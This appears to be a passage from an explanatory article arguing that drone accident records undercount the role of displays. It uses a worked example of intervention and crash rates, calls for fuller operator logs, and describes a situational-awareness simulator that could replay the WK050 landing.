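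Accident categories can also hide the part a display played. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review, cites an analysis in which Joslin attributed 13 of 274 drone accidents and incidents in a US Federal Aviation Administration database to situation awareness. That is less than 5 per cent, but displays may have contributed to more. The review also found that skill errors were among the most frequent causes of drone accidents. If a pilot presses the wrong control because the screen shows the wrong mode, the accident could be classified as a skill error.

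The biggest gap is that successful interventions rarely produce a report. Suppose crews using display A intervene 10,000 times and lose 10 aircraft, while crews using display B intervene 500 times and lose 5. The accident files contain twice as many crashes with display A, but an intervention with display B is ten times as likely to end in a crash. Calculating this requires a count of the interventions that worked. The published findings on WK050 have the same gap, because they don't show how often pilots had cut an engine in time to prevent an accident.

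Companies that keep full logs could supply the missing count. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is a start, but a useful record would also include every request, what the agent could see, how the agent answered and what happened next. For a drone, the log would need to record what the pilot's screen showed as well as the flight data, so investigators could tell whether a warning was visible when the pilot acted.

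Simulators can provide evidence that neither source offers. Maben, Jena and colleagues built one for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, which they describe in *Framework for assessing situational awareness* (2025). The user answers questions during the flight, and the simulator combines the answers with flight data and a log of the user's actions. They have reported only initial usability tests. Researchers could use a simulator like this to repeat a landing like WK050's many times, with and without a message that the aircraft is going around, and count how many pilots cut the engine.
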